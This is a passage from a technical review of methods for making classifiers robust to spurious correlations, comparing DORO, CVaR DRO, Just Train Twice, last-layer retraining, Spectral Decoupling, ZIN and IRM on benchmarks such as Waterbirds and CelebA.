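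DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization) discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest loss in each batch, then applies CVaR at level α to the rest. For the earlier example of ten losses beginning with 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, plain CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.5. With ε = 0.1 and the same α, DORO drops the 3.0 and gets 1.56 from the other nine.

The theory assumes that a fraction of the training data, no larger than ε, comes from an arbitrary distribution of outliers. If the mean squared loss on the clean data is at most σ², every group that makes up at least α of the clean data has an average loss of at most

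$$\max\left(3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO objective on the contaminated data. With α and ε both at 1%, the second term is about 30σ, so the bound says little about a group as small as the blond men in CelebA.

The experiments were more encouraging. On CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On a dataset of online comments the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. DORO also made training steadier, though on CelebA the worst-group accuracy still varied from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 17 points, compared with 21 for CVaR and 9 for ERM. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

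DORO did best on CelebA with α at 0.25, far above the smallest group's share of about 0.008, so the formal guarantee for small groups can hardly explain the improvement. The researchers also selected every model by its worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data, and found no satisfactory way to do without those labels.

DORO can use only losses to tell outliers from minority examples. In the noisy two-feature example, any ε from 0.05 up to just under 0.20 makes DORO discard the whole minority under the spurious rule. That rule then classifies every remaining example correctly, so its loss can approach zero. The stable rule cannot match this until ε reaches 0.20, when the two rules tie. So no ε gives the stable rule a lower objective value, and ε = 0.05 removes exactly the examples that CVaR was supposed to protect. DORO can help when outliers have higher losses than minority examples,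 as might happen with grossly mislabelled photographs.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also points out that the algorithm has no guarantee of convergence, and that its filtering method can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* instead replaces the average in the dual form of CVaR with a truncated median of means, which averages the data in blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so that a few corrupted blocks have little influence.

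DORO also needs a separate loss for each example, which some problems do not provide. In survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death, the usual Cox loss compares each patient who dies with all patients still under observation at that time. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* therefore adjusts two sets of weights by gradient steps during training. One set reduces the weight on suspected outliers, and the other concentrates weight on the hardest fraction α of the rest. When each example has its own loss, the method reduces to DORO. It improved worst-group performance substantially on two medical benchmarks.

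A more radical response is to stop using loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting high-loss examples is fragile even with clean labels, because the selection depends on how the network happened to train. They instead weight each training example by how well its features fit a reference set, built from group-labelled validation data with extra minority examples. Their method keeps its advantage when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups, a case in which an earlier method designed for noisy labels deteriorates badly. The drawback is that group labels now determine the training weights as well as the hyperparameters.

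### When the network fits every training example

A separate problem is that, in large networks, upweighting the right examples may not affect the final classifier. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that minimise a weighted average of the losses, including those that change the weights during training.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on the squared loss. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. However the weights change, the parameters can move only within a space with as many dimensions as there are examples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example perfectly. ERM and any reweighting method that brings the training loss to zero must therefore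 end at that point. The researchers checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, group DRO and a method with fixed weights for each group all arrived at the same parameters. They prove a similar result for extremely wide networks, if the example weights settle at values above zero.

Larger margins always lower the logistic loss, so it never reaches zero. For linear classifiers, the direction of the parameters approaches the max-margin solution however the examples are weighted, provided that the training loss approaches zero, the direction converges and no example's weight shrinks to zero. Puli and colleagues showed that the max-margin solution can depend more on the spurious feature than on the stable one.

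CVaR violates the last condition, since it gives zero weight to every example outside the worst fraction, but it may still lead to the max-margin solution. When α$n$ is at least 1, CVaR lies between the highest loss divided by α$n$ and the highest loss. At large margins the loss shrinks exponentially with the margin, so a factor of α$n$ in the loss corresponds to a difference of only ln(α$n$) in the margin, which becomes negligible as the margins grow. Therefore, among linear classifiers whose weights have a limited size, the one with the lowest CVaR also approaches the max-margin solution as the limit rises. This argument is not in the paper, and it concerns the best classifier at each limit rather than the path that training takes.

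Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to keep the training loss from getting close to zero. For wide networks trained on the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalised network reaches a training loss below a small $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ERM by on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, where group DRO helped only with a strong penalty.

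Early stopping is the other way to avoid this result, because the theorems describe networks that train for an unlimited time. A network that stops training earlier can differ from one trained with ERM, and on some easy tasks it does better. Zhai and colleagues doubt that this works in general, citing studies in which DRO methods barely beat ERM on real applications even with early stopping. They also acknowledge that ordinary networks may not behave like extremely wide ones.

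Group DRO and the last stage of Predict then Interpolate share this problem with CVaR because they also reweight examples. Reweighting also cannot supply examples that the training set lacks. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) observe in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that reweighted distributions contain only the training examples. For instance, giving more weight to the 56 waterbirds on land does not increase their number.

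### Just Train Twice: keep the early mistakes

Liu and colleagues also train on hard examples, but they choose them only once. Their method, Just Train Twice, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Train a new network on all the data, counting each example in the error set $w$ times.

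$$\min_\theta \;\; w \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

In the noisy two-feature example, the first classifier misclassifies exactly the minority, which is 5% of the data. With $w$ = 19, the minority has the same total weight as the majority, so the spurious feature becomes uninformative and the second classifier is the stable rule. Any $w$ between 4.75 and 76 gives the right predictions, because the stable feature then outweighs the spurious one. Just Train Twice thus solves a case in which CVaR fails at every α.

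Choosing the examples again would undo this. The second classifier makes its mistakes where the stable feature is wrong. If a third round counts those examples 19 times, the stable feature is wrong more often than right, while the spurious one is still right 95% of the time. The third classifier goes back to the spurious feature, the fourth returns to the stable one, and so on.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a formula-based reason to trust the first set of mistakes. Suppose that the minority's share of the data is π and that the first classifier follows the spurious feature except with probability $e$. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a misclassified example belongs to the minority is

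$$\frac{(1-e)\,\pi}{(1-e)\,\pi + e\,(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 0.05 and $e$ = 0.01, this is 84%. It falls to 50% when $e$ equals π, so the first classifier must follow the spurious feature closely.

On Waterbirds the error set was less pure than that. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data, from which one can work out its composition:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
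|---|---|---|
| landbird on land | 73.0% | about 1% |
| waterbird on water | 22.0% | about 53% |
| landbird on water | 3.8% | about 27% |
| waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% |

More than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background indicates the correct class. This is probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they were still useful. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed the accuracy (86.0%). The method seems to depend on the mix of groups in the error set, not on which individual images are hard.

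Liu and colleagues then examined which examples CVaR DRO selects. With the best α for Waterbirds, 0.2, the share of waterbirds on land in the worst fraction oscillated between 1% and 10% throughout training. At times the worst fraction contained as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land, whereas the error set contained nearly 90%. On CelebA the best α was 0.0085, exactly the share of blond men. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of the worst fraction than of the error set, but the worst fraction was so small that it contained only 13% of all blond men, compared with 95% for the error set.

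To test whether the changing selection was to blame, they modified their own method so that it recomputed the error set during the second training run:

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no updates (standard method) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Updating every 10 epochs scored 11.5 points lower than updating every 50. The figures support the claim that frequent updates do harm, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed set is critical on this dataset. Updating every 50 epochs did slightly better than never updating, and updating every 20 did worse than updating every 10.

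### What a defender of CVaR can answer

The difference between the two sets is partly an effect of their size. At α = 0.2, the highest-loss fraction of Waterbirds contains 959 images. Even if it included all 56 waterbirds on land, they would make up only 5.8% of it, so the reported upper figure of 10% cannot be exact for a set of that size. The error set had only about 260 images, so waterbirds on land could make up a much larger share of it.

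It may not matter much if the selection also includes many majority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) selects Waterbirds images by how strongly a trained network reacts to changes in the input. It selected about twice as many images as there are minority examples, yet worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The paper's explanation is that giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm, while missing a minority image does more. If so, a large α is reasonable, and the real weakness of CVaR on Waterbirds is that its selection sometimes missed most of the waterbirds on land.

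The stronger reply is that a low CVaR protects every sufficiently large group, whichever examples make up the worst fraction. Just Train Twice protects only groups on which the first network fails, and it needs group labels to tune its stopping time and weight. This reply is convincing for data like the clean example, but not when noise keeps the CVaR high.

The existing experiments do not show which problem dominates on real images. CVaR and Just Train Twice differ in when they choose examples, how many they choose, and whether the others keep any weight. A decisive experiment would vary only when the examples are chosen. It would train two versions of the same method on Waterbirds with corrected labels, one ranking images by the current network's loss and the other by the loss of a fixed early network. Both would select the same number of images, give them the same weight and get the same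 amount of tuning. The researchers would then repeat the comparison after flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels.

If the fixed ranking did better even with correct labels, the constantly changing selection would be the problem, and removing outliers would not fix it. If it did better only after the labels were flipped, label noise would be the main problem. If neither version did better and both failed on new images despite a low CVaR on the training set, the cause would be memorisation, which no choice of examples can fix.

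## Are stable features never learned, or learned and underused?

Spectral Decoupling is based on the premise that a strong spurious feature keeps a network from learning the stable one, but the network may instead learn the stable feature and underuse it. In that case, new weights in the last layer may be enough, whereas a feature the network never learned requires a change in how the whole network trains.

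### Retraining only the last layer

The early layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether those numbers already contain the stable feature:

1. Train a network with ERM on the biased training set.
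2. Keep the early layers fixed and discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out data with equally many examples from each group.

For Waterbirds, the third step used only about 500 images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic identities are a spurious sign of toxicity.

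| Dataset | ERM | ERM with a new last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The new last layer can only reweight features from the earlier layers. Training all layers from scratch on the same balanced images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, so the balanced images alone do not explain the result.

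In a second test, which needed no retraining, the researchers showed ERM networks the Waterbirds birds on plain grey backgrounds, and the lower of the two class accuracies rose to 93.7%. Even a network whose training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background reached 94%, although its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did little better, at 95.5%. The logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This is the form $as + bc$ from the two-feature example, with too large a weight on the background.

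*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ERM. After the same last-layer retraining, it was 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM. Across six datasets, no method that used group or class information kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM after retraining. Similarly, on CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

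Retraining the last layer does not always require balanced groups. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained it on held-out data after balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 67.2% for class-balanced ERM and 87.0% for retraining on balanced groups. On CivilComments it was 80.4%, close to the 81.8% from balanced groups, but on MultiNLI the method did worse than class-balanced ERM. It reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, but the held-out images there show each class equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also nearly balanced the groups.

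LaBonte and colleagues also split an ordinary training set in two, trained the network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data. They call this unexplained, because both parts are equally unbalanced. Memorisation may be part of the reason. A network already fits the minority examples it has trained on, so the last layer's over-reliance on the spurious feature shows up only on new examples. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a last layer refitted on balanced groups from the original training set reached 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% when refitted on held-out data.

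### What pretraining contributes

The image networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the stable feature there instead of from the biased data. Gradient starvation could still affect a network trained from scratch, which has to learn the feature from the biased data.

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources of features:

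| Training of the early layers | Waterbirds, before and after retraining the last layer | CelebA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Biased dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet features alone were enough for nearly all of the recovered accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. The network reached 94% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

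The 53.9% for networks trained from scratch is also hard to interpret. Starvation could explain it, but so could the small training set, since 4,795 images are very few for learning to recognise birds without pretraining. CelebA is more informative because it has 34 times as many images. Networks without pretraining recovered almost as much on CelebA as pretrained ones, so they must have learned hair colour from the biased data.

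Two more experiments used small networks without pretraining. In the first, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two pictures in each image. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom half determined the label. When the halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half well if it showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the training images, a new last layer classified all three kinds of picture almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

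A new last layer can sometimes recover a feature that the network never trained on. Control networks trained only on the top digits, then given a last layer fitted to the bottom halves, reached 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The networks trained at 95% and 99% agreement did better than these controls, so they had learned something specific to the bottom half. At 100% agreement, only the digits network clearly did better than its control.

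The second experiment used coloured handwritten digits in five classes, without deliberately wrong labels:

| Share of training images with the usual colour | ERM, worst group | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

ERM reached 94.5% accuracy when colour and class were uncorrelated. At 95% correlation, plain ERM fell more than 50 points below that baseline, but the retrained network came within three points of it. Most of the failure at this level therefore came from underusing shape features the network had already learned. At 99.5% correlation and above, a gap of 14 to 17 points remained after retraining. Gradient starvation predicts such a loss, although a shortage of examples in which colour and shape disagree could also contribute.

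The premise of Spectral Decoupling is therefore too strong for biases like those in Waterbirds and CelebA, but it may hold when the spurious feature predicts the label in almost every training example.

### A logit penalty does not change the ideal decisions

The penalty has a further limit, which follows from a short argument that is original here and does not come from any of the papers. Let $p$ be the probability that an input has the label +1. If the classifier gives this input the logit $f$, its average loss with the penalty is

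$$p\log(1+e^{-f}) + (1-p)\log(1+e^{f}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$$

Suppose that $p$ is greater than one half. The penalty is the same for a positive logit $f$ and its negative, $-f$, but the rest of the loss is higher for $-f$ by $(2p-1)f$, so the best logit cannot be negative. It cannot be zero either, because the slope of the loss there is $1/2 - p$, which is negative. The best logit is therefore positive, as it is without the penalty. The same argument with the signs reversed covers $p$ below one half.

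With unlimited data and a classifier that can be any function, Spectral Decoupling's penalty changes the classifier's confidence but leaves its decisions the same as ERM's on every kind of input that occurs in training. For example, at $p$ = 0.95 and λ = 0.1, the best logit falls from 2.94 to 1.43, which is still positive. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from finite data, limited capacity or the path of training. If the spurious feature always matches the label in training, this argument does not apply to inputs where the two disagree, because the data does not define $p$ for them.

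In the clean two-feature example, this does no harm because the ideal ERM classifier is already correct on every group. In the noisy version, it prevents the classifier from learning the stable rule at any λ. At λ = 0.1, the best weights are 1.28 on the spurious feature and 0.30 on the stable one, compared with 2.94 and 1.39 under ERM. Both weights shrink, but the ratio of spurious to stable weight rises from about two to more than four, and minority accuracy stays at 0%.

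The argument does not cover the variant with separate settings for each class, because that variant's penalty treats positive and negative logits differently. But the best logit still depends on the input only through $p$, so the variant can only move the threshold on $p$ at which the prediction changes. In the noisy example, no single threshold reproduces the stable rule. When the features disagree, $p$ is 0.83 if the spurious feature points to +1 and 0.17 if it points to −1. The stable rule predicts −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, but when the features agree, it predicts +1 at 0.99 and −1 at 0.01.

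The two-class version of coloured MNIST shows how much the path of training can matter. In its training data, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does, so a classifier that minimised the penalised loss on unlimited data would use colour and reach 85% training accuracy. One that could also memorise the finite training set would score even higher. The Spectral Decoupling network reached only 70.0% in training, far below both. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the gap, since ERM reached 91.1%. The network's test accuracy therefore resulted from the path of training, whose settings the researchers had tuned on test data.

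### Controlling the margins

Puli and colleagues offer one account of how a logit penalty can help without changing the ideal decisions: it can correct the underuse of a feature the classifier already has. In their linear test case, the classifier receives the stable feature as an input, so it doesn't have to discover it. ERM still underuses that feature, while training with the penalty reaches 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data.

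They call any loss that stops margins from growing without limit "margin control", and count the logit penalty as one of four such losses. With $u$ for the margin, $\ell(u)$ for the logistic loss and σ for the function that turns a logit into a probability, the other three are:

| Loss | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty | $\ell(u)+\lambda\log(1+u^2)$ | penalises large margins more gently than a square |
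| Damped | $\ell\big(u\,(1-\sigma(u/T))\big)$ | lowest at a margin of about 1.28$T$ |
| Stitched | $\ell(u)$ up to $u=\tau$, then $\ell(2\tau-u)$ | falls until the margin reaches τ, then rises |

(The paper gives 0.278$T$ as the location of the damped loss's minimum, but this is the value of the damped margin at that point.) The sign argument applies to all of these losses because each is lower at a positive margin than at the negative margin of the same size.

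On real data, all four losses beat ERM when the researchers tuned every method with group labels. The logit penalty, with class-specific settings, raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. These are averages of two runs, and ERM's score on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds by training a new last layer on balanced data. If the networks trained with the penalty learned equally good features, they still left much of the bird feature unused, though they did not have balanced data to train on.

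ERM itself can limit margins under some settings. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues changed ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points by varying the weight decay and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on majority and minority groups alike. Puli and colleagues suggest that large, unstable steps kept the margins from growing. Two ERM networks can thus use the same features very differently.

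A penalty on the weights works differently from a penalty on the logits. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied five penalties on the weights of a final linear layer whose inputs mix stable and spurious features. They mention Spectral Decoupling but do not analyse it. They show that an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, can move all the weight to a spurious feature that is perfectly correlated with a stable one. They also argue that an L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, always reduces the weight on spurious features, though it may suppress stable ones too.

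The claim about L2 is too strong. Suppose the outcome equals the stable feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Without a penalty, least squares gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225. The proof by Hong and colleagues shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, not that every weight does. A penalty of the same strength on the squared outputs would give weights of 0.91 and 0, lowering the classifier's confidence without shifting weight to the spurious feature. If the two features were perfectly correlated, neither penalty could identify the stable one.

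### Fast and slow spurious features

If starvation is the problem, the speed at which a network learns the spurious feature should matter, because a feature that lowers the loss early leaves less time for learning anything else. Joshi and colleagues tested this with SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups. One version has a spurious feature that varies little and is quick to learn, and the other has a more varied one that takes longer. Networks learn the spurious feature before the class features in both versions.

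| Method | Worst-group accuracy, fast feature | Worst-group accuracy, slow feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| New last layer on balanced groups | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| ERM with balanced groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

ERM did worse with the fast feature, as starvation predicts. But a new last layer worked about equally well in both versions, which suggests the early layers had learned the class features to a similar degree. The extra damage from the fast feature came mostly from how the last layer used the class features.

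Just Train Twice lost nearly eight points of accuracy with the slow spurious feature. It uses a first network's early mistakes to identify the minority, and these are less reliable when that network has only partly learned the spurious feature. SPARE and EIIL also infer groups from a first network. SPARE lost four points, but EIIL did not lose accuracy, so slow features do not reduce accuracy for every method that infers groups.

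The theory behind Spectral Decoupling suggests that it should help more with the fast feature, where one feature dominates early, but these experiments did not test the method.

### When saturation helps

A spurious feature that brings the majority's loss close to zero can also make the minority more influential. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026) measured this in small transformers trained to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The spurious feature was whether the largest integer is odd or even, and it agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples. A run counted as successful if at some point it got all 2,048 test examples right, where the spurious feature always disagreed with the label.

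| Agreement in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% of runs | 43% of runs |
| 90% | 0% of runs | 77% of runs |

At 90%, the networks first learned the spurious feature and got almost all the misleading examples wrong. Those examples then dominated the gradient, and most of the two-layer networks went on to learn the sum. The one-layer networks stayed with the spurious feature, even though the misleading examples dominated their gradient too.

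The two-layer networks thus learned the stable feature even though the spurious one had saturated, and the saturation may have helped. The theory of gradient starvation focuses on the signal that majority examples lose once they have large margins, but the minority's signal can be enough if the network has room for a second feature. A logit penalty would keep the majority's loss from approaching zero, so it could make these networks worse if saturation allows minority examples to dominate the gradient.

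The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the researchers tested no method for reducing bias. The benefit of a second layer is also uncertain. On one of their four tasks, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer network in 27%. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs solved the original task at some point, but 15 of them later returned to the spurious feature.

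### An experiment that could settle the question

Izmailov and colleagues list gradient starvation among the techniques whose features researchers should still evaluate by retraining the last layer. To do this, researchers would train networks from scratch on a large dataset such as CelebA, with and without the original logit penalty and with equal tuning. They would then measure worst-group accuracy before and after fitting a new last layer on the same balanced data.

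If the penalty raised accuracy only before retraining, it would be correcting how the network uses features that ERM had already learned. Training a third set of networks with the penalty applied only to the last layer, on top of fixed ERM features, could confirm this. If accuracy rose by the same amount, changing the early layers would be unnecessary. If the penalty also raised accuracy after retraining, it would have produced better features, as intended.

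The test would need two controls. Networks trained on the same number of images without the spurious correlation would show how much of any remaining gap comes from a shortage of data. Networks trained only to predict the spurious feature would show how much a new last layer can recover from features learned for another purpose.

Repeating the comparison at several strengths of correlation, with spurious features that are learned quickly and others that are learned slowly, would test the theory further. If starvation is real, the penalty's advantage after retraining should be largest when the spurious feature is learned quickly and almost always predicts the label correctly, as in the coloured digits at 99.5%. If the advantage disappeared after retraining even there, that would be strong evidence against the premise of Spectral Decoupling.

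## Can the data alone show which feature is spurious?

Retraining the last layer recovers an underused feature only if someone knows which feature should get more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues used group labels to determine this in their experiments. A method without group labels needs some other basis for weighting the bird over the background, and a single training set does not contain one.

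### One dataset, two possible worlds

In the pooled data of the noisy two-feature example, one feature, "colour", is right in 95% of cases and the other, "shape", is right in 80%. So far colour has been the spurious feature, right in 100% of the first environment and 90% of the second. But the same pooled data could come from two environments in which colour is the stable feature, right 95% of the time in both, and shape is the spurious one, right in 90% of the first and 70% of the second.

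| Colour | Shape | Shape stable: first, second environment | Colour stable: first, second environment | Pooled, in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80%, 72% | 85.5%, 66.5% | 76% |
| right | wrong | 20%, 18% | 9.5%, 28.5% | 19% |
| wrong | right | 0%, 8% | 4.5%, 3.5% | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 0%, 2% | 0.5%, 1.5% | 1% |

No amount of pooled data can distinguish these worlds, so a method that uses only pooled inputs and labels learns the same classifier in both. Suppose that the spurious feature predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time once the classifier is in use. A classifier that follows shape is then 80% accurate if shape is the stable feature and 10% accurate if colour is. One that follows colour is 10% accurate if shape is stable and 95% accurate if colour is. Even a rule that randomises its predictions cannot guarantee more than about 52% accuracy in both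 worlds.

Group labels identify the spurious feature because whoever defines the groups has already chosen which feature to ignore. If shape is the stable feature, the minority groups are the 5% of examples in which colour suggests the wrong label, and if colour is stable, they are the 20% in which shape does. Either choice can be sensible, since a program that reads digits should ignore colour but one that separates ripe fruit from unripe fruit should use it.

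### The impossibility theorem and its conditions

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) give a similar pair of worlds in *ZIN* and then prove a general result. They define the stable features as the direct causes of the label. They show that for any process that generates the pooled data, another process generates exactly the same distribution but has different stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. Any reason to prefer one process must therefore come from outside the pooled data, though the theorem does not imply that the two are equally plausible.

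They also tested this on two training sets of coloured digits. In both, shape matched the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Shape was the stable feature in one set and colour in the other, and the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of the test data.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
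| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure trains one network mostly on examples that a second, deliberately biased network does poorly on. EIIL infers environments from the pooled data. Only IRM, which used environment labels, did well on both versions.

Full environment labels are not strictly necessary. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ that comes with each example, such as the time or place of recording. It looks for the split of the data by $Z$ that most changes how the classifier's features relate to the label, and penalises the classifier for using features whose relationship to the label changes.

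Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, which is also the lowest log loss that any classifier can reach from $X$. Let $C$ be the stable features, $S_k$ any one spurious feature, and $\rho(Z)$ a split based on $Z$. ZIN needs two conditions:

$$H(Y \mid C, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid C) \quad \text{for every split } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid S_k) - H(Y \mid S_k, \rho(Z)) \ge \delta > 0 \quad \text{for at least one split } \rho$$

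ZIN therefore needs two conditions to hold. No split can change how the label depends on the stable features, and for each spurious feature, at least one split must change how the label depends on it. Lin and colleagues prove that, given further assumptions such as a sufficiently flexible classifier, ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold and fails if either does not.

The environments in the table above satisfy both. If shape is stable, knowing the environment lowers the uncertainty that remains after seeing colour from 0.199 to 0.163 nats, but leaves the uncertainty after seeing shape at 0.500. If colour is stable, knowing the environment lowers the uncertainty after seeing shape from 0.500 to 0.468 nats, but leaves the uncertainty after seeing colour at 0.199.

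The first condition rules out splits that can depend freely on the label. If all positive examples went into one environment and all negative ones into the other, the environment would determine the label and every feature would look unstable. So $Z$ must carry no information about the label beyond what the stable features contain.

In an experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles and gender was the spurious feature. Given seven other annotations as $Z$, including youth, eyeglasses and blond hair, ZIN reached 67.3% accuracy in the worst test environment. ERM reached 47.6%, and IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. With only one annotation, ZIN did no better than ERM, which would be expected if that annotation revealed little about gender.

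### What the three methods use instead

CVaR DRO relies on a minimum group size, α. Its guarantee holds whichever feature is spurious, because it covers groups defined by either one, but α does not identify which feature to ignore. On the noisy pooled data, CVaR DRO either predicts no better than chance or predicts from colour, depending on α but not on which feature is stable.

Spectral Decoupling works by favouring weaker features. On coloured MNIST this helped because the weaker feature, shape, was the stable one. If colour had been the stable feature, the same pooled images would have produced the same network, and its use of shape would have been a fault.

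Predict then Interpolate uses the environments, which distinguish the two worlds, but in this example it learns to follow shape in both. If colour is stable, it is also the stronger feature, so the method discards the feature it should keep, as in the earlier example with a strong stable feature. IRM does not need the spurious feature to be stronger, because it checks whether the same classifier is best in every environment. But on the coloured digits and beer reviews, IRM only matched ERM unless Bao and colleagues tuned it on test data.

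### How different the environments must be

Bao and colleagues trained Predict then Interpolate on 45 pairs of environments built from beer reviews about aroma. In each environment, the artificial word agreed with the rating at a rate between 80% and 89%. Test accuracy rose as the gap between the two rates in a pair grew, and as the word became less reliable overall. The researchers write that when the environments are identical, the difference between stable and unstable correlations is undefined and the algorithm has no signal for telling them apart.

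The ratio in the proof of Theorem 1 in "Predict then Interpolate" shows that the signal weakens as the two environments' rates get closer. If the word agrees with the rating in 89% of examples in the first environment and 80% in the second, it would agree in 33% of the first classifier's mistakes on the second environment, a clear reversal. With rates of 81% and 80%, it would agree in 48%. With equal rates, both labels would be equally common among the mistakes for every input, so the mistakes would contain no information about any feature. Like the theorem, these figures assume that the classifier draws its predictions at random from the true probabilities.

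Other methods also depend on the gap. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, the spurious feature was right 99.9% of the time in one environment. As its reliability in the other environment rose from 70% to 90%, IRM's worst test accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.5%. The smaller gap is only part of the reason, because the spurious feature also became more reliable on average. The 45 pairs are more informative because they vary both the gap and the average reliability.

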